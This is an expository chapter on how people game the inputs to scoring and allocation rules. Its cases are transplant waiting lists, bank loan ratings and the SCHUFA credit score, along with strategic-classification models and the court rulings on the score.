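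A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a score of 15. If the form also lists two dialysis sessions, the score rises to 28 with the same laboratory results. Bilirubin would have to rise more than thirtyfold to raise the score as much.

All these inputs are hard information, but doctors could still falsify them. In 2012 a scandal broke in Germany over what *Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers* describes as waiting-list manipulations at several centres. These had made patients' cases look more urgent than they were. National auditors then examined all 24 liver programmes and in 2013 reported serious breaches at four of them. Some of the false entries recorded dialysis that had never taken place. This was input manipulation, which means changing a rule's inputs to change its result, without changing the rule.

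The average scores could not have exposed the fraud on their own. Somebody had to compare the forms with the patients' files, because scores at transplant also rise when organs are scarce and only the sickest patients reach the front of the queue. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* says that 43% of the German patients who received livers through MELD in 2010 had scores of 30 or more, and that this may point to a specifically German problem. But *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that at Berlin's Charité hospital, the mean score at transplant rose from 15.8 to 20.1 between 2005 and 2012, while the number of transplants fell from 139 a year to 68.

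After the scandal, centres had to involve several specialists in each listing decision, including one from outside the transplant team, and auditors began regular inspections. In 2013 parliament made it a crime to falsify a patient's data for the waiting list. The law did not apply to the best-known case because the conduct predated it. A court in Göttingen acquitted the transplant surgeon in that case in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Inspections work well against this kind of manipulation because auditors can check whether a reported dialysis session appears in the hospital's records.

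### Treatments that earn priority for a heart

In the United States, doctors could move a heart patient up the transplant list without writing anything false. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, introduced six priority levels for adults in October 2018, with status 1 the most urgent. Many candidates are in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart doesn't pump enough blood. A patient on inotropes, drugs that help the heart muscle pump, could qualify for status 3. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter that inflates and deflates in the main artery to assist the heart, could qualify for status 2.

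Treatment therefore served as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the risk of dying without a new heart. The doctors who choose the treatment also want their patient to get the heart. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, recounts that commenters warned about this in 2016, noting that balloon pumps were easier to insert than some devices that earned a lower status. The OPTN's heart committee tightened the conditions but kept the pump in status 2 because patients with pumps then died about as often as others in that group. In 2018 the OPTN's ethics committee warned that doctors could raise a patient's priority through more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

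According to Carmack, the share of heart patients who had a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the new rules to nearly 40% afterwards. Colvin, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that patients whose only device was a balloon pump or ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, received 8.8% of hearts in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019.

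These figures overstate how much doctors changed their treatment. If hearts go first to people with pumps, more recipients will have pumps even if cardiologists treat patients as before. A better comparison would include everyone who arrives in shock, whether or not they later receive a heart.

*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) made that comparison at 14 hospitals, using 384 admissions for shock caused by heart failure. At seven American transplant centres, the share of patients who received a temporary device rose from 25.4% before the new rules to 42.6% in the year after. At the other seven, which were American hospitals without transplant programmes or Canadian hospitals, the share barely changed, from 24.5% to 24.1%. Using national data for 2016 to 2020, Alhuneafat, Ghanem and colleagues also found that balloon-pump use rose only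 at transplant centres, with a surge in 2019 (*Impact of UNOS Policy Changes on Intra-aortic balloon pump Utilization*, 2024).

Steitieh, Beale and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Mechanical Circulatory Support utilization, Left Ventricular Assist Device implantation*, analysed a larger sample of 643,655 hospital stays for cardiogenic shock from any cause. Balloon-pump use rose from 15.1% to 41.6% among patients who received a heart, although it fell from 13.3% to 11.3% overall and did not rise among shock patients at transplant centres taken as a whole. Even at transplant centres, only 4.4% of shock patients received a heart under the new rules, so a large change in the care of likely recipients could have little effect on the average. The findings are consistent with doctors treating most shock patients much as before and changing course mainly for those who might get a heart.

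### Better care, advocacy or gaming

Many cardiologists saw nothing improper in this. Some told the OPTN that balloon pumps were their preferred treatment, and that patients with pumps died less often on the waiting list because the pumps worked. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a study of high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, offers them some support. After the 2018 change, the use of mechanical support among these patients shifted significantly, and fewer of them died or deteriorated on the waiting list. Three-year survival after transplant stayed about the same.

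A cardiologist can also argue that a doctor's duty is to their own patient. If a pump is medically acceptable and likely to bring a heart sooner, recommending it is good advice under the current rules. On this view, the rule is at fault, and a doctor who refused to take advantage of it would only disadvantage one patient for the sake of other people's principles.

Hospitals without transplant programmes had the same reasons to adopt better care, but their use of the devices stayed flat. This is the best evidence that medical benefit alone doesn't explain the rise in pump use at transplant hospitals. Steitieh and colleagues add that balloon pumps had been losing favour for two decades, partly because several trials found no survival benefit, though patients waiting for a heart may differ from those in the trials.

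Deaths on the waiting list are harder to interpret. They would fall if pumps kept people alive, but also if doctors gave pumps to healthier patients or if patients with pumps waited less. Carmack cites a 2023 analysis of 3,638 status 2 patients, half of whom received a heart within six days. The patients with balloon pumps had a risk of death closer to that of status 3 patients than to that of status 2 patients with other devices. This suggests the pump had become a poor measure of urgency, whatever the doctors' motives for using it.

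The statistics cannot establish why a particular doctor inserted a particular pump. German auditors could check whether a reported dialysis session had taken place, but an American auditor who opened the file would find that the patient did have the reported pump. Whether the doctor was advocating for the patient or gaming the rules depends on what the doctor would have done if the pump had earned no priority, and the file doesn't record that.

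### Stricter evidence and more exceptions

The OPTN responded by asking for more evidence. Under a rule its board approved in December 2023, a centre that wants status 2 for a patient with a balloon pump must normally have tried inotropes within the previous seven days, either one drug at a high dose or two at lower doses. It must also show that the drugs failed, using three measurements taken within 24 hours: systolic blood pressure below 90, low heart output and high pressure in the lungs' blood vessels. Patients in an emergency, such as those who have just needed resuscitation, can skip the drugs. After public comments, the committee also made an exception for patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

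The new rule still gives doctors some discretion. Several commenters wanted it to state how long a centre must try the drugs, but the committee left that to the physician. But a true report that the patient has a pump is no longer enough by itself.

When the OPTN applied the new test to 2,206 past balloon-pump listings, between 65% and 83% would have failed, depending on which records it used. The share of unjustified listings may have been lower. The old status 2 forms didn't ask about inotropes, so some patients may have received them without the forms showing it, and doctors could have treated patients differently if they had known about the test.

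The committee also expected centres to switch devices, so it applied the same conditions to other pumps that doctors can insert through a blood vessel. The switch was already under way, according to figures from Colvin and colleagues. The number of recipients with a balloon pump peaked at 952 in 2021 and fell to 791 in 2024. Over the same years, the number with an Impella, a small pump that sits inside the heart, rose from 4 to 1,103, although part of that increase comes from changes in how the registry classified devices. Federal review of the new forms delayed the rule until 17 September 2025, so the registry's 2024 figures cannot show whether it worked.

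An earlier change gives some reason for optimism. In October 2022 the OPTN amended the conditions for renewing a patient's status. By 2025 it had two years of monitoring results, and members of its policy oversight committee appeared to agree that the change had met its objectives, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). However, this is the organisation's view of its own rule.

Stricter rules can also push doctors towards asking for exceptions, which are effectively overrides. A centre can argue that a patient is as urgent as others in a higher status despite not meeting its conditions. One aim of the 2018 reform was to make such requests rarer. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that centres had made at least one request for 11,508 (38%) of the 30,369 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and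 May 2025. Regional review boards approved 96.9% of the requests.

Meehl's test for a claimed broken leg was to check how often such claims had been right. Transplant exceptions do badly on this test. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients listed by exception died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, so the rule doesn't seem to have underestimated their urgency as a group.

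The review also comes late. A patient gets the higher status as soon as the centre submits the request, and the board typically receives it three days later. By then, 26.1% of the patients had received a heart. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of them. Ahn and colleagues could reconstruct the ranking for 163 of those 174 transplants, and found that 11,374 other candidates should have had a chance at the heart before the recipient. Far fewer people actually lost a heart, since each heart could have gone to only one of them.

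The OPTN's heart committee expected the September 2025 rule to bring more exception requests at first, according to the same minutes. The committee also decided to pursue reform of the review system, possibly with a single national board and with reviews before a patient gets the higher status. That would be a lot of urgent work, because the regional boards already handle 800 to 3,900 forms a month, most of them about exceptions.

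Another option is to use inputs that doctors can't easily change. Ahn and colleagues describe a newer risk score for heart patients, based on five laboratory values and a few devices, which predicts deaths on the waiting list better than the six statuses do. A balloon pump adds no points, but ECMO still counts. People can also misreport medical facts, as the German case shows.

The time a patient has spent on a heart pump is harder to manipulate. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*, examine a rule that moves stable patients with a long-term implanted pump up to status 3 after six years and status 2 after eight. But the rule will reach very few people. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* estimates that if the rule's first phase, due in September 2026, had applied on 1 June 2025,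 it would have moved up two of the 3,214 adults on the list.

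## Loan officers who changed the inputs to a bank's scoring rule

At one large European bank, a fixed rule decided consumer loan applications. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could edit the figures they had entered and ask for a new score. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. Officers scored them 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times each. They scored at least half of the applications only once, but scored one 69 times.

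The rule used only hard information, combining five scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). One score came from an outside credit bureau. Three others reflected the applicant's account history, any earlier loans with the bank, and personal details such as age. The fifth, the financial score, used income, costs, assets and liabilities, which the loan officer typed in. The system automatically refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off, which the bank tightened from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009 because it was worried about the European economy.

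Officers earned a fixed salary and a bonus worth up to a quarter of it. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. A better rating also raised an officer's fee, but the average fee for making a loan was about 20 times the gain from improving a rating by one step, so nearly all the reward came from getting an application past the cut-off. The bank ranked its officers against each other at least once a week and left their targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off.

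Nobody checked individual entries before the bank granted a loan, but officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate, and risk managers later inspected a random sample. The bank's ordinary records kept only the last scoring of each application. Berg and colleagues used data from the one risk-management system that stored every attempt. The bank rarely used this system, and most officers didn't know about it.

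### Five scorings in thirteen minutes

On 4 May 2009 a loan officer entered an application for 4,000 euros. The table shows what happened next.

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused by the system |
| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused by the system |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but rejected by the officer |
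| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Refused by the system |
| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

The extra 50 euros of income did not change the rating. The application passed only when the officer cut the recorded liabilities by 13,000 euros. The officer then rejected the application by hand and entered liabilities of 19,000 euros, perhaps to correct the figure. When the application failed with that figure, the officer went back to 10,000 within a minute and made the loan. Berg and colleagues think the final figure was clearly not a correction.

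The ordinary records would show only the last line of the table. An auditor who ran the rule on those inputs would get a rating of 11 and find nothing wrong.

### Attempts followed the cut-off

A single case like this could be an exception, so Berg and colleagues compared how often officers rescored applications on either side of the cut-off. They then checked whether the pattern moved when the bank changed the cut-off. The next table shows the average number of times officers scored an application, grouped by its first rating.

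| First rating | Cut-off at 14 (2008) | Cut-off at 11 (2009–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

In 2008 the number of scorings jumped between ratings 14, the worst passing rating, and 15. When the cut-off changed, the jump moved to between 11 and 12. Messier paperwork that needs more corrections would not explain that move, although weaker applicants may well have such paperwork. After allowing for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found roughly 30% more scorings when the first rating failed.

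The officers changed the inputs that were easy to change. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score improved substantially between the first and last scorings, while the other four scores barely moved. About 16% of these applications had a passing rating at the last scoring. Officers made more attempts for larger loans, which earned them more. They made fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account history that officers could not edit.

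### Corrections or false entries

An officer may have a good reason to score an application again, such as a mistyped income. If the changes were honest corrections, loans scored several times should be no riskier than others with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues therefore compared how many borrowers in each group defaulted within a year.

At the 2008 cut-off of 14, the default rate was 7.1% for loans scored once or twice and 12.1% for loans scored more often. At the later cut-off of 11, the rates were 7.8% and 10.1%. Further inside the cut-off, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. In 2008, for example, when 11 was still a comfortable pass, the rates at that rating were 4.7% and 5.8%.

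Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of times a loan was scored (1.63 extra attempts) was associated with a 10 to 15% higher default rate in relative terms. About 2.5% of borrowers defaulted within a year, so this amounts to roughly three or four more defaults per thousand loans.

The details of the edits also suggest manipulation. Defaults were more common when officers rescored quickly, which left little time to check anything. Lowering an applicant's recorded liabilities or costs predicted default, but raising income or assets did not. An officer needed a document to add income but could remove a debt by leaving it out. The first rating predicted defaults, but the change between the first and last ratings did not.

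We can't tell from these averages which officers lied. Customers whose applications took several attempts may also have been riskier in ways the rating missed, but that should have raised defaults at every rating, and the gap appeared mainly at the cut-off. The bank had calibrated its ratings to past defaults. Manipulation undermined that calibration, because an 11 that an officer reached after several edits carried more risk than an 11 on the first attempt.

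In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, so dismissing a few officers would not have solved the problem. Berg and colleagues also report that officers with weak results manipulated more towards the end of the year.

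Some economists had expected a rule like this to prevent such behaviour, but the sales staff at this bank supplied some of the inputs to the score. Inderst, for example, concludes from a theoretical model of lending that credit scoring lets a bank pay strong sales incentives without compromising the quality of its approvals. This is plausible if the sales staff can't influence the score.

The ban on overrides may even have made the officers' discretion harder to see. Hoffman and colleagues could count hiring managers' exceptions because when a manager hired an applicant rated red over one rated green, both ratings stayed on record. When a loan officer deletes a debt, the file complies with the rule, so there is no exception to count.

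Making only the first scoring count might not solve the problem, because officers might then enter the lower debt at the start. Berg and colleagues found no sign that officers had slanted their first entries, but officers had no reason to do so while they could try again.

### When changing an input pays

A simple model explains much of this behaviour. In this model, a person alters an input when the gain from crossing the cut-off outweighs the drawbacks, which can include effort, the risk of getting caught and a bad conscience. Computer scientists call the study of such situations strategic classification.

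Suppose an applicant is d points short of the cut-off, the officer earns B euros if the application passes, and the cost of moving the score by d points is ½kd². The number k describes how hard the inputs are to change. Editing pays if

B > ½kd², or equivalently d < √(2B/k)

With a fee of 50 euros and k = 4, the officer edits only applications that are up to 5 points short. If editing takes a quarter of the effort (k = 1), the limit doubles to 10 points. The model also predicts that moving the cut-off will change whose inputs people manipulate. When the European bank moved its cut-off in 2009, it became worthwhile for officers to edit the inputs of applicants rated 12, and they made fewer attempts for those rated 15, who were now further from passing.

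Many rules have no single cut-off and instead pay a little more for each improvement. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model a rule that adds β to a person's reward for each unit of some behaviour x. If the person's natural level is x₀ and the cost of departing from it is ½c(x − x₀)², the best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c

At that point, one more unit would cost as much as it earns. People therefore change an input most when its weight (β) is large and the cost of altering it (c) is low. This is one form of Goodhart's law, an economist's 1975 observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

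Manipulation harms predictions mainly when people differ in their ability or willingness to manipulate. If everyone's inputs shifted by the same amount, the rule's designer could subtract the shift. The bank could have corrected for officers who all understated every debt by 10%, but not for a mix of honest and dishonest officers it couldn't tell apart.

The model leaves out changes that improve the outcome. A borrower who pays off a debt to get a better rating becomes a safer borrower, which a bank should welcome.

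### A rule designed to withstand manipulation

Companies commonly respond to manipulation by keeping a rule secret and retraining it when it stops working, but retraining can be slow. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated an extreme case in which the most informative input was also the easiest to change. A standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 when people behaved naturally and almost 4,000 once they responded to it. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced the error, but the designers would have had to announce about a thousand successive rules before the result nearly stabilized.

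The proposed alternative is to choose weights that will predict best after people have adjusted to them. In the simulation, this reduced the error under manipulation to 1.9. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on today's data. When nobody manipulated anything, the same rule had an error of 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the standard rule.

To use this method, a designer must know how hard each input is to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders base small loans on how customers use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use and paid participants to change particular habits. One offer was three shillings for each text message sent after 6 pm, up to 1,000 shillings a week (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix).

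People could change how many texts they sent more easily than how many calls they made. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complicated ones, such as how much call lengths varied. Participants who described themselves as good with technology also found it easier to manipulate these quantities.

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The app used a standard rule for some participants and a manipulation-resistant one for others. Some learned only what the app was guessing, while others saw the formula and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

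Björkegren and colleagues found that revealing the formula worsened performance by 23% for the standard rules and 9.3% for the resistant ones. Both estimates are fairly imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Making a rule resistant may also reduce accuracy only slightly when the rule stays secret. For the rule that guessed income, the fitted model predicted a typical error of $3.57 for the standard version and $3.58 for the resistant one. With the formula public, the predicted errors were $3.88 and $3.59.

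These results matter for human control because openness is one of the main reasons to use a fixed rule. If a bank loses less accuracy by publishing its formula, it has less reason to keep the formula secret from applicants.

The method would be harder to apply to the European bank's problem. The Kenyan participants actually sent the extra texts, and the American cardiologists actually inserted the balloon pumps, but a loan officer only had to type a smaller number. A rule designed to resist manipulation gives almost no weight to an input that is very easy to falsify, and a bank that ignored debts would lend to people who already had too much debt. The bank would do better to make false entries harder, for example by having someone else check them.

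### A second reviewer with different incentives

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied such a check using 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers entered the data, and a rule sorted the applications by rating and by loan size relative to the home's value. Officers could approve the safer applications themselves. The riskier ones went to a risk manager, who made the final decision, and the system refused fewer than 1% outright.

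Loan officers earned more by lending more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank held them responsible for excessive defaults. They worked in one city, never spoke to the applicants, and usually decided within a day or two from electronic copies of the documents. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work. Neither the loan nor the couple's income allowed for the cost of that work, and the risk manager refused the application.

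Comparing reviewed loans directly with the others hides the effect of the reviews, because the reviewed loans were riskier to begin with. Over two years, 3.2% of them defaulted, compared with 2.8% of the others. Berg instead compared loans just on either side of the cutoff for a review. In the later part of the study, among loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value, borrowers rated 5 needed no review, and 4.4% defaulted. Those rated 6 were rated slightly riskier and needed a review, but only 2.5% defaulted.

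Berg also studied a change in May 2009, when the bank began requiring reviews for more types of loan. Defaults fell sharply among the newly reviewed types but not among the others. Overall, Berg estimates that involving risk managers cut defaults by more than half.

Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. If their refusals alone had halved the default rate, the 20% they refused would have had to include about 60% of the future defaulters. That would require very good selection, so loan officers may also have prepared applications more carefully, or dropped weak ones, when they expected a review. The default rate also doesn't count the business the bank loses by refusing people who would have repaid.

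The result seems to conflict with evidence that people usually do worse when they overrule a formula. Berg concludes that this evidence doesn't explain what happened at this bank. The risk managers had information that the rating lacked, such as the condition of a house, and they received no bonus for approving loans.

Some loan officers also changed their entries so that an application would no longer need a second review, and Berg had to correct for this by using the first figures they entered. A bank could counter this by also sending a random share of the apparently safe applications for review.

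Loan officers may also inflate ratings because they expect a reviewer to lower them. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found that loan officers in small-business lending proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers anticipated this and partly reversed it. The resulting rating depends partly on a guess about how much the loan officer exaggerated, which makes it a poor input for a rule that treats ratings as accurate.

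Banks can also change the incentives directly. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) had experienced loan officers make more than 14,000 decisions on real applications from an Indian bank's files under different pay schemes. Compared with modest pay for loans that performed, bonuses for volume reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size, while a scheme that also penalised defaults raised profit per loan by up to 3.5%. However, officers put less effort into screening when they had to wait three months for their money, and real defaults often take longer than that to appear.

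A European bank had some success using both rewards and penalties. Behr, Drexler and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, studied more than 45,000 loans by 240 officers. Officers whose loans began to go bad spent more time on the struggling borrowers and made fewer new loans, which were of above-average quality.

### When an AI model fills in the form

Suppose the bank replaces the officer's typing with an AI model that reads payslips, account statements and letters. The model gets no bonus and no weekly ranking, so it has no financial reason to enter liabilities of 10,000 euros when a statement shows 23,000. This would remove the motive behind the manipulation that Berg and colleagues found, provided that officers can't edit the result.

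Loan officers might still influence the inputs when an AI model reads them from documents. An officer could choose which documents to upload, or run the model again if its readings vary. Suppose a borderline application has a 10% chance of passing on each reading, and the readings are independent. After five readings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even though the officer has typed no false numbers. The bank could prevent this by keeping the first reading as the input and requiring someone without a sales target to approve any repeat.

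If the company that supplies the model earns a fee for every loan granted, it has the same incentive as the loan officers, but a small change in how its model treats an ambiguous debt could affect thousands of applications at once. The company could also bias the model unintentionally. In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, officers with volume bonuses rated the same loans as less risky even though the ratings had no effect on their pay. Engineers could fall into similar wishful thinking when they decide which of a model's errors to fix first.

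Applicants also still have a motive to change the inputs, and they may find it easier to do so. At the European bank, they could influence the form only through the officer. A model that reads applicants' own letters lets them influence the input directly. This lowers k in the earlier formula, so changing an input becomes worthwhile for people further from the cut-off.

People already adapt what they write and report to the systems that will process it. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies spend many millions of dollars a year to make their websites rank higher in search results. They also cite a study in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. By 2020, a quick search found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

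Applicants may not even need to misreport anything to influence a language model. In Priest's experiment, rewriting a complaint in another style was sometimes enough to change an AI system's decision about money. An applicant who learned which style worked could benefit from it, and a reviewer who compared the letter with the facts would find no error. Clear writing can also help a model understand a case correctly, so a bank can't treat every polished letter as manipulation. It could have the model rate two versions of the same facts to see how much the wording matters.

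An AI reader makes some checks easier. The European bank's risk managers inspected a sample of files, but a second model could compare every entry with its source document before the bank pays out. If an applicant leaves out a debt altogether, however, the file has no source document for it, and the bank has to ask somebody else, such as a credit bureau, to find it.

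## The SCHUFA credit score and the banks that relied on it

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit bureau. It holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. That is nearly every adult in the country. Businesses regularly run a credit check when someone opens a current account or signs a mobile phone contract.

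SCHUFA sells banks a risk score. To calculate it, SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. Until 2026, the score was a percentage that gave the estimated probability that the person would pay. Blasek (2025) counts six versions for different industries, built from more than 250 criteria.

When a bank bought the score, SCHUFA produced the input and the bank wrote the rule, so the input-only design was split between two companies. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot explains that many lenders considered more than the score but automatically refused anyone below a threshold, so a poor score was usually enough for a refusal.

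### Why neither company gave reasons

The applicant who challenged this arrangement is called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in her case, SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

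OQ knew only the percentage, so she could not tell which entry had hurt her or whether 90% would have been enough. The lender couldn't have told her much more, because a bank that buys a score generally doesn't know how the seller calculated it. Blasek describes how this can leave an applicant without an explanation. The bank names the score as the reason but cannot explain it, and SCHUFA, which could, replies that it has made no automated decision and so has to give only general information.

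OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

### When a score is a decision

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and the CJEU reads it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include people's right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and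 to contest the decision. A person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU held that the first condition was met because the GDPR does not define "decision" and the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second was met because a computer produces the score from personal data. The third depended on how lenders used the score. The Wiesbaden court had described a lender that "draws strongly" on it, and had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. Calculating the score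 is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, and the ban applies to SCHUFA unless an exception applies.

A decision can meet this test even if the score is not the only criterion. The loan rule with three conditions would probably meet it, because the bank refuses everybody whose default score is 20% or more, however high their income. The university admissions officers read scores alongside essays, and their choices barely followed the scores, so their decisions would probably not meet it. The judgment gives no figure for cases in between, such as a lender that refuses 70% of applicants with poor scores.

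The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position that it merely prepares other companies' decisions. If only the lender's act counted as a decision under the GDPR, SCHUFA would escape the safeguards and would not have to explain its score, while the lender would have to give an explanation that it could not give. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". SCHUFA's position still has some merit, because it has no contract with the applicant and does not set the cut-off, and one bank may accept a score that another rejects. The EU's AI Act, a later law, has its own provisions for systems that only prepare a decision.

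That reasoning puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It is less convincing about who decides, because the bank chose the cut-off and SCHUFA cannot explain that choice. An applicant who wants the full reason for a refusal needs an explanation from both companies.

Genicot welcomed the ruling but criticised it for resting on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could count as a decision when one bank buys it and only as information when another does. SCHUFA must also tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the score is later used.

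### Proving that the score mattered

German courts soon disagreed about how an applicant could prove that a lender had drawn strongly on a score. In April 2025, a regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). Three months later, the higher regional court in Munich required a claimant to show specifically that a company's decision had rested at least largely on the score (OLG München (2025)). Few applicants can do that, because the bank holds the evidence.

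The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed the problem on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the main case. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had given companies about him over the previous year. The probabilities it had reported to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

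The court held that an applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision around the same time. Judges will then presume that the score was largely responsible for the decision unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The court also considered the objection that German law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, and answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same answer applies to any organisation that cites its formal power to decide as proof that a model's output does not determine its decisions.

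The German judges followed a second CJEU ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of 27 February 2025, in deciding what SCHUFA must explain. According to Pfitzer's summary, they took from it that a company need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, but the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. If a company calls the explanation a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the secret against the person's interest in knowing.

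SCHUFA's 2023 letter would not have met this standard. It listed types of data, such as past payment problems, and rated each on a scale from "++" to "–". The Federal Court of Justice said SCHUFA would also have to explain how it arrived at those ratings, how it weighed the types of data against each other, and why anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores, had occurred.

Formally, though, SCHUFA won. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments against SCHUFA and sent four cases back to the appeal court in Dresden. The Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, because under the CJEU's third condition a score that no company relied on is not a decision. SCHUFA says it calculated one general figure, the "base score", only for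 the consumer's information and never sent it to companies. If that is true, nobody has a right under these rules to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) praises the presumption for ending the "ping-pong" between bank and bureau, but objects that people get a detailed explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The court's reading does follow from the CJEU's conditions. But an explanation after a refusal cannot help anyone predict that refusal, and someone who knew in advance that one old entry was lowering their score could deal with it before applying.

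### Twelve criteria that add up

By the time of that judgment, SCHUFA had already begun to replace the disputed scores. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a single score from 100 to 999 points, intended to replace all six industry versions. SCHUFA says that the score has twelve criteria, each worth a certain number of points, and that anyone can add them up. Consumers and companies see the same number. The previous scores dated from 2016, and SCHUFA says that consumers have since changed their behaviour, for example by taking out more very small loans.

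In the notation used for the loan rule, the unreadable g(z) becomes

s = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂

where each p is the number of points for one criterion. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 600 and an applicant has 585. (These numbers are invented.) If the table shows that a longer history with one credit card would add 20 points, the applicant knows that time alone will take them past the cut-off. Nobody could have worked that out from a score of 85.96%.

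Most of the twelve criteria probably pass the decomposability test that the old percentage failed, since they describe facts such as how long someone has had a credit card. The evidence on simple formulas also suggests that a sum of a few relevant facts need not predict much worse than a complicated model. That evidence is a reason to expect little loss of accuracy here, though it does not measure the loss.

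SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent credit score. The points show how much each criterion counts, but not why it counts that much or whether people with 585 points default more often than people with 600.

Many lenders were also still using the old scores. According to SCHUFA, about 25% of the companies that had bought the industry scores were using the new score by the summer of 2026, but only eight of its 100 largest score customers were. SCHUFA expected about 50% of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to use it by the end of the year. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch, so the transition runs until the end of 2028.

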